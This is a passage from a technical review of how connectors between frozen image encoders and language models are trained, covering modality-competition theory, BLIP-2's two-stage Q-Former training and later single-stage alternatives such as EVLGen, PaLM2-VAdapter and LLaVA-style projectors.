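| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.19 | 0.8 | 13.3 | 16.8 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the network takes nearly 17 times as long to learn $x_B$ as to learn $x_A$, and for most of that time it relies on $x_A$ alone. In every row, a unit of $x_A$ and a unit of $x_B$ contribute equally to $y$. The long delay comes from their correlation, which leaves little error for $x_B$ to remove once the network has learned $x_A$.

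The order of learning depends on the scale of the inputs as well as on how well they predict $y$, so the network can learn the less useful input first. Suppose $x_A$ and $x_B$ are uncorrelated, with variances of 9 and 1, and $y = x_A + 4x_B$. Then $c_A$ is 9 and $c_B$ is 4, so the network learns $x_A$ first and takes 2.25 times as long to learn $x_B$. But $x_A$ accounts for only 9 of the 25 units of variance in $y$, and $x_B$ accounts for the other 16. If $x_A$ is recorded in units three times as large, its variance becomes 1 and its coefficient becomes 3. It still carries the same information, but $c_A$ falls to 3 and the network learns $x_B$ first.

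The point where the two paths join also affects how far the slower input lags. If they join after one layer, the network computes $v(a\,x_A + b\,x_B)$. The shared weight $v$ appears in the gradients of both $a$ and $b$, so as $x_A$ increases $v$, $b$ grows along with $a$, and the network has no phase in which it uses only one input. If the paths join later, the slower input has more small weights of its own. If it has $n$ layers to itself, all of size $u$, they grow at a rate proportional to $u^{n-1}$. With the remaining error held constant at 1 and any shared layers already at full size, growing from 0.01 to 1 takes about 1 unit of time for one layer, 4.6 for two, 99 for three and about 5,000 for four. When the paths join only at the output, extra layers slow the input learned first by a similar factor, and the ratio in the formula stays the same.

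In all these cases the network eventually learns $x_B$, but it may never do so when there are fewer training examples than weights. If $x_A$ consists of 100 numbers and there are only 50 examples, the network can usually fit every training label from $x_A$ alone, including the part of the label that came from $x_B$. That leaves no error, so $c_{B|A}$ is zero and the unimodal phase never ends.

### Competition and greed in nonlinear networks

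Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, prove a more pessimistic result for nonlinear networks. They assume that each modality contains a distinct feature for every class, but that in a small share of examples the feature is too weak to identify the class. Each modality has its own one-layer encoder with small random starting weights, and the network adds the encoders' outputs. A network trained on one modality learns all the class features and fails only on the examples with weak features. A network trained on both reaches zero training error, but for each class it usually learns the feature from just one modality.

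Which input the network learns depends partly on chance. At the start of training, each encoder has one neuron that happens to be best aligned with the class feature. In the early steps, this neuron's alignment $\Gamma$ grows at a rate proportional to $\Gamma^{q-1}$, where $q$ is at least 3 and depends on the shape of the activation function. If $q = 3$ and the two encoders start with alignments of 0.011 and 0.010, the second has reached only about 0.1 when the first reaches 1, so a 10% lead has become tenfold. The leading encoder then fits the training examples of that class, and the other stops improving. A stronger signal makes an input more likely to be learned, but Huang and colleagues show that the weaker input always has some chance.

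The jointly trained network's test error is then a weighted average of the errors of the two single-input networks. If those are 2% and 10%, and the better input wins for 70% of classes, joint training gives about 4.4%, which is worse than using the better input alone. The same ordering held in a product classification task with text and images, where the text-only network outperformed the joint one. For some classes, the image encoder from joint training had zero accuracy.

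In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose that a network comes to rely on whichever input it can learn from fastest and then stops learning from the others. Their networks have one branch per input. The branches are connected at several layers, and each makes its own prediction. They measure reliance by replacing what one branch receives from the other with its average over the training set and recording the relative fall in accuracy. In a network that recognises hand gestures from colour video and depth video, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from the depth branch, while the depth branch lost 1% without information from the colour branch.

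In a control experiment, networks trained on two copies of the same input showed an imbalance that had no preferred direction and averaged about zero across many runs. With two different inputs, the imbalance consistently favored one of them, by about 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the dataset. Random starting weights alone would not produce this consistent imbalance, so a real difference between the inputs must be involved.

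They also added training steps that speed up learning from the neglected input. In one dataset, each example pairs a coloured digit with a grey one, and the colour predicts the label in training but mostly does not in testing. The joint network scored 45.3%, compared with 99.1% for a network given only the grey digits, and the extra steps raised the joint score to 91.0%. The gains on natural data were small. Gesture recognition accuracy rose from 79.8% to 80.2%, well within the variation between runs. A simpler version that chose the extra steps at random made the gesture network rely more evenly on its inputs but reached only 79.9%, so more balanced use of the inputs evidently does not guarantee higher accuracy.

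The results of Wu and colleagues also limit how widely the theorem of Huang and colleagues applies. Ordinary joint training did slightly better than the best single input on gestures (79.8% to 77.6%) and on three-dimensional objects (90.1% to 89.3%), so both inputs must have contributed something.

### From two trained branches to a frozen language model

Nearly all these networks begin with every branch untrained. A frozen language model has finished training before the connector starts, so text and image do not compete to be learned first. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude systems built on pretrained encoders from their analysis. In their account, the random starting weights determine which modality is learned, and this cannot apply to a trained language model paired with an untrained connector. By analogy, a similar competition might occur between neurons inside the connector, but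 the theorem does not imply it.

The effect of existing predictions on the remaining error does carry over, because it follows from the loss. To show this in the linear model, let $x_A$ stand for the text and fix its weight at $c_A/\sigma_A^2$, the best value without the image. Only the two weights for the image, $x_B$, are trained, again from 0.01. They grow at the rate $c_{B|A}$ from the start, whereas in joint training they grow faster before the text has been learned. For inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the estimated time to learn the image is $4.6/0.19$, or about 24 units, compared with 13 in joint training.

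The final result also differs. The text's weight is fixed at 1.45 and the image's weight settles at 0.19, although both are 1 in the rule that generated the data. This works well on average because text and image usually agree. But when they disagree, for example with $x_A = 2$ and $x_B = -1$, the system gives 2.71 instead of the correct answer, 1. Text alone would give 2.90. This is a simple version of the green banana example, and it doesn't assume that text is simpler than images. The text is learned first because the language model is trained first.

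Goyal and colleagues conjecture that language is the simpler signal. Shah and colleagues and Marty and colleagues measure simplicity relative to the input of the part of the network being trained. For a connector, that input is the output of an already trained encoder. The colour of a banana may be a complicated function of the pixels but a simple function of the encoder's vectors, in which case simplicity bias would favour it. Simplicity bias therefore helps more to explain what a connector learns from the picture than whether text or image comes first.

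The theory also suggests that a connector should learn a fixed prompt early. Suppose the correct connector output is $2 + 0.5s$, where 2 is a constant shift towards caption style and $s$ is an image feature with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the connector has two layers whose weights start at 0.1, plus a constant, called a bias, added at the end. The bias gets halfway to its target after 0.7 units of time, and the image path after 3.9. The bias learns faster because every caption pushes it in the same direction, while the push on the image path depends on the picture and has to pass through two small weights. Real language models do not respond linearly, so the example only illustrates the order of learning. If that order holds, the loss with a wrong image should fall early in training, and the gap between the losses with wrong and right images should grow later.

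Permanent neglect of the image is less likely while the language model stays frozen. In the theorem of Huang and colleagues, one input stops improving because the other has already fitted the training data. A fixed prompt cannot fit the data this way, since its loss stays at or above $H(a \mid q)$. Wherever the image would help, some error therefore remains to drive learning, and the theory predicts delayed and partial use of the image. Once the language model also trains, particularly over several passes through a small dataset, it can memorise answers from the wording of the questions. This removes the remaining error, as in the case with 50 examples and 100 numbers, and can make the neglect permanent.

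The exact time ratios do not transfer to vision-language models, because they assume tiny starting weights, plain gradient descent and no normalisation layers, and connectors commonly differ on all of these. Wu and colleagues also add up a separate loss for each branch, whereas a vision-language model has one loss at its output. They ran the gesture task once with pretrained branches, and joint training beat the best single input by 4.2 points, up from 2.2 with untrained branches. This fits the idea that pretraining helps a network use both inputs, but they pretrained both branches, so the test does not show what happens when a trained text side is paired with an untrained image side.

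### What a separate first stage should do

Marty and colleagues point out that, in the compression account, pretraining shortens the description of a complex rule. In the digit example, suppose an earlier stage has already taught the network most of what it needs to read shapes, so that the shape rule takes 300 bits to describe instead of 2,000. Shape then replaces colour as the preferred rule at about 310 examples instead of 2,400. The earlier stage needed data too, but that data need not contain the shortcut. By the same reasoning, the benefit of the earlier stage should shrink as the data for the later stage grow.

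In the linear model, a first stage gives the image weights a larger starting value. With a fixed text predictor, starting at 0.1 instead of 0.01 halves the estimated time before the model learns the image weights, from 24 units to 12. If the image is the only input in the first stage, its weights also grow at the full rate $c_B$, which is 2.8 in the example, rather than at 0.19. But with the text predictor fixed and enough data, training ends at the same image weight wherever it began, so a first stage would only save time. A lasting difference in grounding after long training would suggest a cause outside this simple case, such as memorisation or the nonlinear competition that Huang and colleagues describe.

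The loss used in the first stage should matter as well as its timing. Suppose a connector has to decide whether a caption belongs to a picture, and every caption appears equally often with the right picture and with a wrong one. The caption alone then gives no clue, so the connector has to use the image, although a coarse cue may be enough when the wrong pictures are very different. Caption generation still allows the model to rely on text alone. In theory, a representation stage that includes matching should therefore help more than an alignment stage, which relies on caption generation. An alignment stage can still help, because it trains the image path while the language model cannot yet memorise answers.

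*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) argues against training the parts separately. It claims that pretraining on text and adding a vision network later gives representations that miss information available only from text and images together. Training the connector first does not solve this problem, because the language model has still learned from text alone.

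## BLIP-2's two training stages and what removing the first one shows

BLIP-2, published in January 2023, is the best-known system with a separate representation stage. Li and colleagues argue that a text-generation loss alone is "insufficient to bridge the modality gap" between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. As evidence, they report an ablation in which question answering became much worse without the representation stage. This could have happened because the connector learned to produce the same prompt for every image, or because it trained badly in some other way.

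### Inside the Q-Former

The Q-Former's 32 query vectors are trained weights, so they start out the same for every picture. They pass through a stack of transformer blocks with two kinds of attention. In self-attention, each vector takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors in its own sequence. In cross-attention, which the Q-Former has in every other block, the mixture comes from the frozen image encoder's output. For a query $h_k$ and image features $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and leaving out details such as normalisation, the cross-attention update is

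$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + W_O \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{kj}\, W_V v_j, \qquad \alpha_{kj} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_k)\cdot(W_K v_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where the $W$ matrices are trained weights and $d$ is the length of the vectors in the dot product. The weights $\alpha_{kj}$ add up to one for each query. A query with most of its weight on the patches that show the banana takes in mainly what those patches contain. After the last block, the 32 vectors are the output $Z$, whatever the resolution of the picture.

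Image information can enter the Q-Former only through cross-attention. If cross-attention added nothing, $Z$ would be the same for every image, making it a fixed soft prompt. An untrained Q-Former is probably close to this. Li and colleagues initialize most of its weights from BERT, a small language model, but initialize the cross-attention layers randomly. The attention weights are then likely to be nearly equal, so every query receives roughly the same average of the whole image.

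The Q-Former also contains a text transformer that processes captions during the first stage. Caption tokens and queries pass through the same self-attention layers, where an attention mask determines which vectors can take information from which others. Caption tokens have no cross-attention to the image, so they can get information about the picture only from the queries. The whole module has 188 million parameters.

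### Three losses and their masks

In the representation stage, the Q-Former trains on image-caption pairs with three losses at once. Each has its own mask.

The contrastive loss rewards the Q-Former for matching each picture to its own caption among all the captions in the batch. The text transformer condenses a caption into one vector $t$. The similarity $s$ between a picture and a caption is the highest of the 32 similarities between the query outputs and $t$. With $N$ pairs in the batch, $s_{ij}$ for picture $i$ and caption $j$, and a scaling constant $\tau$, the usual form of the loss is

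$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The attention mask prevents the queries and the caption from attending to each other. Otherwise, the queries could copy the caption into their output and match it perfectly without using the picture.

If the prompt $Z$ is the same for every picture, each caption is equally similar to all of them, and the loss cannot fall below $\ln N$. This is about 7.4 with the 1,680 pairs per batch that Li and colleagues used for their larger encoder. A coarse cue can still lower the loss. If $Z$ conveyed only which of 20 equally common scene types a picture shows, the loss could fall by $\ln 20$, or 3.0, to about 4.4. Contrastive learning therefore also allows shortcuts, but they must use information from the image.

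The second loss is for image-grounded text generation. The text transformer predicts the caption one token at a time, with the same kind of loss as in the generative stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid Z, t_{<i}).$$

Each caption token can take information from all the queries and from earlier tokens. The queries cannot take information from the caption, because otherwise they could pass back the words the model is supposed to predict. The tokens have no direct access to the image features, so any visual information that helps to predict them has to come through the queries.

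This mask stops copying, though the text transformer can still predict each word from the earlier ones. Unlike the frozen language model in the next stage, the text transformer is being trained, so it can learn caption style in its weights. This reduces the training pressure on the queries to supply that style as a fixed prompt.

In image-text matching, the Q-Former classifies a picture and a caption as matched or unmatched. Here the mask lets queries and caption tokens exchange information freely. Copying the caption does no harm because the answer is now the label "matched" or "unmatched", which the caption does not contain. A small classifier produces a score from each of the 32 query outputs, and the average decides. With $m = 1$ for a matched pair, $m = 0$ for an unmatched one and $\hat{p}$ for the predicted probability of a match, the loss is

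$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = -m\log \hat{p} - (1-m)\log(1-\hat{p}).$$

Li and colleagues train on hard negatives, which are unmatched pairs chosen to be difficult. A coarse scene cue is not enough to distinguish one beach from another, so these pairs push the queries to supply finer detail.

| Loss | Queries take information from | Caption tokens take information from | Lowest loss without the image |
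|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | queries, image | caption | $\ln N$, about 7.4 for 1,680 pairs |
| Text generation | queries, image | queries, earlier caption tokens | entropy of the captions alone |
| Matching | queries, image, caption | queries, caption | 0.69 if half of each caption's pairs match |

Two of the three losses therefore give no reward for ignoring the picture, which is the main theoretical reason to expect the stage to help with grounding. Li and colleagues tested the contribution of the text-generation loss by leaving it out when they fine-tuned the first-stage model to retrieve captions for COCO pictures. The right caption ranked first for 84.5% of the pictures without the loss and 85.4% with it. They did not report a similar test for question answering, so it is unclear which loss matters most once the connector is attached to a language model.

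### Attaching OPT and FlanT5

In the generative stage, the 32 query outputs pass through a linear layer and enter the frozen language model ahead of the text. Li and colleagues tried two families of language models, OPT and FlanT5. OPT predicts each token from everything before it, so it receives the 32 vectors and has to produce the caption. FlanT5 has an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. For this model, they split each caption in two, gave the encoder the image vectors and the first part, and trained the connector on the loss for the second part. Unlike OPT, FlanT5 had already been through instruction training on text.

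The representation stage lasted 250,000 steps and the generative stage 80,000. With the larger image encoder and OPT, the Q-Former processed about 420 million image-caption pairs in the first stage and 154 million in the second, counting repeats. The data contained 129 million images. For each web image, a captioning model wrote ten new captions, CLIP ranked these and the original by how well they matched the image, and the two best went into the training set.

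With both training stages, BLIP-2 did well for its time. Without any training on visual questions, its best FlanT5 version scored 65.2% on VQAv2 and its best OPT version scored 54.3%. Frozen, an earlier system with a language model about the same size as the larger OPT, scored 29.5%.

### Question answering without the first stage

Li and colleagues also trained the Q-Former with the generative stage alone and tracked its zero-shot accuracy on visual questions. Without the representation stage, accuracy was substantially lower than in the two-stage version, with both OPT and FlanT5 as the language model. They also report that OPT "suffers from catastrophic forgetting where performance drastically degrades as training proceeds".

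The BLIP-2 paper plots the comparison, but its discussion of the plot gives neither scores nor the length of the runs. If the single-stage runs also lasted 80,000 steps, the two-stage Q-Former had trained on almost four times as many pairs. Some of its advantage could then come from the extra training rather than from the three losses. A fair test of those losses would train the single-stage version for longer.

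In *Expedited Training of Visual Conditioned Language Generation via Redundancy Reduction* (2023), Jian, Liu and colleagues retrained BLIP-2 to compare it with EVLGen, their own faster system. They report that without the first stage, BLIP-2 collapsed whether it was trained for 80,000 or 250,000 generative steps. At their batch size of 1,600, the longer run covers about 400 million pairs, so too little training is an unlikely explanation, at least with OPT-2.7B, the language model they used. Their table has crosses instead of scores for the collapsed versions, so how far performance fell is unknown.

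EVLGen has the same image encoder, language model and training data as the retrained BLIP-2, but a different connector and no representation stage. Its connector, a transformer that also starts from BERT weights, processes all 256 patch vectors and merges the most similar ones at each layer until 28 are left. It trains only on the captioning loss. GQA, in the table below, is a set of questions about objects in real scenes and how they relate.

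| System | Representation steps | Generative steps | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | COCO captions (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | none | 80,000 or 250,000 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| BLIP-2 | 250,000 | 80,000 | 44.6 | 30.6 | 26.0 | 137.7 |
| EVLGen | none | 150,000 | 46.9 | 30.8 | 24.8 | 137.0 |
| EVLGen | none | 250,000 | 48.4 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 139.1 |

EVLGen matched or beat the two-stage BLIP-2 on most of these tests. With Vicuna-7b as the language model, it was 3 points behind on VQAv2 (54.8 versus 57.8) and slightly ahead on captions. The captioning scores show that EVLGen uses its images, because a fixed prompt would produce the same caption for every picture and could not score near 139. The generation loss alone therefore does not cause collapse, even with both large networks frozen.

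The retrained BLIP-2 is not an exact copy of the original, which scored 53.5 on VQAv2 with the same language model. Jian, Liu and colleagues left out Visual Genome, one of the original datasets, and could download only about four fifths of the web images.

### How a frozen model can appear to forget

OPT's weights were frozen during training, so it cannot have undergone catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense, in which training on a new task overwrites the weights a network needs for an old one. Li and colleagues give the risk of forgetting as one reason for freezing the language model. Training did change OPT's input, because the connector's 32 vectors precede every question.

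Suppose that OPT, given only the words of the banana question, assigns "yellow" a probability of 0.6. The training captions contain no questions, and many of them begin with "a", so the connector can lower its loss with vectors that make OPT more likely to write "a bunch of fruit on a table". If these vectors still strongly affect OPT after it reads the question, it might assign 0.7 to "a" and only 0.1 to "yellow", and then write a caption where the test expects one word. Without the 32 vectors, OPT would still give its original answer. These numbers are invented, but accuracy on questions could fall in this way while the training loss on captions improves.

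This might also explain why OPT did worse than FlanT5. A model trained to follow instructions may keep to the question even when unhelpful vectors precede it. Li and colleagues do not test this, and the two models also differ in other ways.

A habit of captioning cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the two-stage BLIP-2 trains on the same kind of captions for 80,000 steps and still answers questions. The retrained single-stage version also collapsed on COCO captions, where writing a caption is the right response. In that run, at least, the connector seems to have failed at the task it was trained on, or one close to it.

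### Shortcut or bad optimisation

The shortcut explanation is that, without the first stage, the Q-Former finds a fixed prompt or coarse cue that lowers the caption loss and learns little more about the picture. This is plausible because the query vectors are trainable and can act as a prompt even if cross-attention contributes nothing. The explanation fits the decline in accuracy with OPT less well, because a fixed prompt that suits the data should bring accuracy to a modest level and keep it there. Frozen's control, trained on blacked-out images, still scored 26.2 on VQAv2.

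Jian, Liu and colleagues instead suspect that the Q-Former's randomly initialised queries and cross-attention make optimisation difficult. EVLGen's connector merges similar patches, so its vectors correspond roughly to regions of the picture even before training. The comparison fits their explanation, but it also fits the shortcut explanation, because EVLGen has no free query vectors that could become a fixed prompt.

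*PaLM2-VAdapter* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained a perceiver resampler, the kind of query-based connector that Flamingo uses, between a frozen image encoder and a frozen PaLM 2 language model. The resampler had 256 learned queries and no representation stage. With the smaller of two image encoders, it reached 81.4 CIDEr on COCO captions and about 53% on VQAv2. Learned queries and a caption loss are therefore not enough to cause collapse either. Li and colleagues say their single-stage Q-Former is similar to this kind of connector, so the resampler's success makes their result harder to generalise.

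Small changes to the resampler had large effects on accuracy when Xiao and colleagues compared designs using only image-text data. VQAv2 accuracy ranged from 32.2% to 52.5% depending on where they placed the normalisation layers, which control the size of vectors. Doubling the width of the attention layers from 768 to 1,536 reduced accuracy from 52.5% to 32.1%. The training loss and stages were the same in every run, so design details alone can cause a drop of 20 points. Bad optimisation is therefore a plausible explanation for BLIP-2's result as well, although the weaker versions of the resampler may also have used the image less.

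Xiao and colleagues' test was easier in one respect, because they put four text-only questions with answers before each VQAv2 question, which showed the language model what form the answer should take. Li and colleagues used only a short template and settings that favour brief answers. If part of BLIP-2's problem was that OPT wrote captions instead of answers, examples like these might have reduced it.

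A smaller experiment shows that a Q-Former can train without the first stage when the data contain questions. In *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding*, Choraria, Basu and colleagues (2023) attached an untrained Q-Former to a frozen FlanT5 of about 240 million parameters and trained it on VQAv2 for roughly 50 passes. It reached 57.7% on the validation questions, well above the roughly 44% that Cadene and colleagues report for a model given only the question, but the two systems are too different for an exact comparison. The score is also not zero-shot, so it is little evidence of what the Q-Former would have learned from captions alone.

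Choraria and colleagues also changed where the Q-Former's output enters FlanT5. When they sent it directly to the decoder and gave the Q-Former the language model's encoding of the question, accuracy rose to 63.3%. They argue that a Q-Former's output resembles a language model's intermediate vectors more than its word embeddings. The change did not alter the training loss, which again suggests that some connectors are harder to train than others.

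Li and colleagues report no test in which they removed the image or swapped it for another. Such tests would have taken little compute, since they need no further training. The table shows the pattern of loss on new captions that we would expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Wrong image compared with no connector output | Right image compared with wrong image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | much lower loss | no difference |
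| Coarse cue | much lower loss | lower loss, but only if the wrong image shows a different kind of scene |
| Failed optimisation | little gain, or a higher loss | little or no difference |
| Unfinished training | lower loss | small difference that is still growing |
| Good reading of the image, but disrupted question answering | lower loss | clearly lower loss |

A frozen language model's score without connector output stays the same throughout training. Comparing OPT's accuracy with that score would have shown whether it fell below what OPT could get from the question alone. If so, the connector's vectors were lowering accuracy, and a lack of visual information could not be the only problem. Swapping the images would have shown whether the Q-Former ever began to depend on the picture, and whether it later stopped.

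The ablation is good evidence that BLIP-2's connector needed the first training stage. The case that a text shortcut was the reason is much weaker, because EVLGen and the perceiver resampler trained on captions alone without collapsing.

### Target prompts learned from text alone

The first stage of BLIP-2 prepares the connector from the image side. Jian and colleagues also prepared it from the language side, using the P-Former, a network they built to find target prompts from sentences alone. The P-Former condenses a sentence into one vector and expands it into a prompt, and a frozen OPT-2.7B then reconstructs the sentence from that prompt. A contrastive loss keeps the vectors for different sentences apart, and a penalty keeps the prompts close to real word embeddings. They trained the P-Former on 12 million sentences.

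They then trained BLIP-2 on about four million image-caption pairs with an extra loss, the squared distance between the connector's output and the P-Former's prompt for the right caption:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \lVert P_\theta(E(x)) - R(t) \rVert^2,$$

where $R(t)$ is the P-Former's prompt for caption $t$. A fixed prompt does badly on this loss. The best constant output is the average of all the target prompts, which leaves an error equal to their variance. The loss also acts directly on the connector's output, so its derivative does not have to pass through the language model.

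| Extra loss used in | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 46.8 | 25.9 | 30.5 |
| Representation stage only | 51.4 | 29.2 | 32.8 |
| Generative stage only | 50.4 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Both stages | 52.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |

The full version almost matched the original BLIP-2, which had trained on 129 million images and scored 53.5 on VQAv2. Extra text accounts for only a little of the improvement, since a P-Former trained on four million sentences from the image-caption data itself still raised the VQAv2 score to 51.7.

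The extra loss improved question answering by several points but made almost no difference to retrieval. When Jian and colleagues matched COCO pictures with captions, the right caption came first for 78.4% of pictures without the loss and 78.7% with it. Some of the difficulty in joining a connector to a frozen language model therefore seems to come from the form of the prompt, not from how much the connector extracts from the image. Every BLIP-2 run in the table includes the original representation stage, so the experiment does not show whether the P-Former could replace that stage.

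A small video experiment comes closer to that test. It used a plain transformer as its connector and 26,000 training videos. The system scored 56.6 CIDEr when trained on the caption loss alone, and 60.9 when it was first trained for ten passes with the P-Former loss. Part of the gain may come from the additional training itself.

### A small language model as the connector

Xiao and colleagues called it an open question whether connectors need pretraining, and they built PaLM2-VAdapter to try to improve on the perceiver resampler. They first trained a small PaLM 2 model, with 108 million parameters, to write captions from the frozen image encoder's output. They then placed this model, with a single resampler layer in front of it, between the encoder and a larger frozen PaLM 2. The small model's output vectors now serve as the larger model's prompt, and it no longer writes text itself. Both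 stages train on captions and use no contrastive or matching loss.

They also compared three ways of starting the same connector, which isolates the effect of its earlier training.

| Connector's starting weights | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.2 | 50.8 |
| From text pretraining | 81.3 | 52.1 |
| From text pretraining, then captioning | 83.0 | 53.8 |

The captioning stage added 1.7 points on each test, and a random start scored 3 to 4 points lower than the full sequence. These differences are much smaller than in BLIP-2 and closer to what the theory's linear model predicts with a fixed text predictor, where a better start mainly saves time. The new connector converged sooner, after 60,000 steps compared with 250,000 for the resampler. But the connectors differ in design, and the 60,000 steps do not include the earlier captioning stage, which took 8 hours compared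 with about 20 for the second stage.

A larger image encoder also raised the resampler's CIDEr score only from 81.4 to 82.4, while it raised PaLM2-VAdapter's from 83.0 to 89.6. The larger encoder evidently supplied useful information that the resampler did not pass on. Xiao and colleagues did not swap images either, so the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from finer visual detail.

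### The recipes that followed

The 2026 overview *From Pixels to Prompts* still presents BLIP-2 as a template of "frozen backbones plus a trainable bridge", but newer systems rarely train a connector this way. Training time was one obstacle. Jian, Liu and colleagues needed about eight days on eight A100 processors for the representation stage and two more for the generative stage. They note that most later systems built on BLIP-2 reused its released Q-Former and the matching image encoder. The representation stage does not involve the language model, so one trained Q-Former can be used with several language models. Choraria and colleagues add that nobody can now repeat the original pretraining exactly, because the LAION web data went offline.

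Projector-based training is now more common. It replaces the representation stage with an alignment stage and trains the language model later. A projector has no query vectors that must first learn which image features to attend to. It also often receives features from an encoder already trained to match images with captions, so the encoder has already learned some of what BLIP-2's first stage teaches.

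Some connector training still uses contrastive losses, especially where a system must compress an image into very few vectors. *Fwd2Bot* (2025) uses a LLaVA model to compress each image into a small set of vectors, 16 in one comparison, and trains them with both a text-generation loss and a contrastive loss. The compressed vectors were worse at retrieval when trained with the generation loss alone.

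## Training a connector with the text-generation loss alone

BLIP-2's ablation tested only one kind of connector, the Q-Former. Projectors usually begin training with the text-generation loss alone, which Li and colleagues called insufficient. If their claim held for all connectors, these projectors should learn little about the images.

### LLaVA's alignment stage and the case for skipping it

*Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaVA-1.5's alignment stage, which trains only the projector, on 558,000 image-caption pairs. Each caption is at most a sentence long. The input contains only the image vectors, with no question or instruction, so a fixed prompt could lower the loss a lot. Instruction tuning on 665,000 examples follows.

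The usual argument for the first stage is that it protects the language model. The survey *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (2025) says that freezing the language model during alignment reduces catastrophic forgetting compared with updating it throughout. This argument applies whether or not the model learns shortcuts.

Karamcheti and colleagues left the stage out and went straight to instruction tuning. Averaged over 12 tests, the single-stage models did slightly better (p = 0.006), and training cost 20 to 25% less. These are four of the tests, for language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters:

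| Test | 7B, two stages | 7B, one stage | 13B, two stages | 13B, one stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 |
| GQA | 62.3 | 62.6 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| VizWiz | 51.3 | 54.3 | 54.8 | 56.4 |
| TextVQA | 46.4 | 44.5 | 48.7 | 48.0 |

Only VizWiz, which includes unanswerable questions, shows a sizeable gain from skipping alignment. VizWiz scores also depend strongly on text-only training data. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed 40,000 text-only conversations from the instruction data, the single-stage 7B model fell from 54.3 to 44.8 on VizWiz but stayed at 77.1 on VQAv2. That gain may therefore have little to do with vision. On TextVQA, which requires reading words in pictures, both single-stage models did slightly worse.

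*Cambrian-1* (2024) repeated the comparison with about 20 image encoders and reached the opposite conclusion. Each system used Vicuna-7B as its language model and the same 737,000 instruction examples. The table gives average scores over all benchmarks for some of the encoders.

| Image encoder | No alignment stage | About 0.5 million captions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
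| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 48.8 | 48.1 |
| Supervised ViT-L/16 | 40.1 | 39.7 |
| DFN-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 38.8 | 45.6 |
| OpenCLIP ConvNeXt-XXL | 41.8 | 50.5 |
| DFN-CLIP ViT-H/14 | 36.8 | 50.6 |

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Karamcheti and colleagues ran their test with OpenAI's CLIP, and for that encoder the stage added only 0.6 points in *Cambrian-1*. A few other encoders produced a poor system without the stage and a working one with it. The CLIP system's score rose further, to 50.5, with 1.2 million captions, but those captions came from a different collection, so the extra gain does not separate the effect of caption quantity from that of caption quality.

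The results for DFN-CLIP ViT-H/14, the worst case, look much like what a text shortcut would produce. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the system scored 2.7 without alignment and 29.8 with it. On MMMU, where the wording gives away much of the answer, the score hardly changed (33.7 without alignment and 35.7 with it). The system still reached 50.5 on GQA without alignment, but *Cambrian-1* also reports that models with their vision disabled beat guessing by nearly 40 points on that benchmark. A projector that had failed to train would produce the same pattern, and there is no image-swap test to distinguish the two explanations.

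Without an alignment stage, a projector might fail to train simply because its learning rate is too low. In the two-stage runs of Karamcheti and colleagues, the learning rate was 0.001 during alignment and 0.00002 during instruction tuning. Some encoders may need the projector to train for a period at the first rate, which is 50 times higher. If so, raising the learning rate for the projector alone during instruction tuning might replace the alignment stage. Neither paper separates the effect of the stage from the effect of its learning rate.

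Reports from 2025 have not settled whether the connector needs its own training stage. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes joint training for LFM2-VL that starts with text only and lowers the share of text to 30% over the first 5% of steps. This gradual start made a separate connector stage unnecessary, but the developers kept the stage because it did no harm. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes a connector-only stage, before training on 3 trillion tokens. Its developers tried training the encoder along with the connector while the language model was still frozen. They suspect that the encoder then compensates for weaknesses in the language model, which somewhat harms its own perception.

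Other developers have found that training only the connector is too restrictive. *Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) mentions that TinyLLaVA also unfreezes parts of the encoder and of a small language model. It adds that VILA's developers found they had to train the language model during this stage to preserve its ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

All these systems eventually train the language model, so a good final score cannot show what the projector learned while the language model was frozen. Li and colleagues' claim was about the frozen case.

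### Connectors compared on the same frozen networks

*SAVERA* joins Vicuna-7B to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and keeps both networks frozen throughout. It trains every connector only on captions from Conceptual Captions. This is a harder test than one with CLIP, which has already been trained to match images with captions.

The next table includes two measures of false statements, CHAIR and POPE. CHAIR is the percentage of captions that mention an object missing from the picture, so lower is better. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. CIDEr scores are multiplied by 100 to match those given earlier.

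| Connector | Vectors | COCO captions (CIDEr) | CHAIR | COCO-QA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projector | 576 | 28.6 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 61.7 |
| Two-layer projector | 576 | 46.9 | 11.3 | 33.5 | 66.8 |
| Projector on merged patches | 144 | 51.1 | 13.8 | 34.1 | 57.2 |
| Convolutional connector | 144 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 23.9 | 73.9 |
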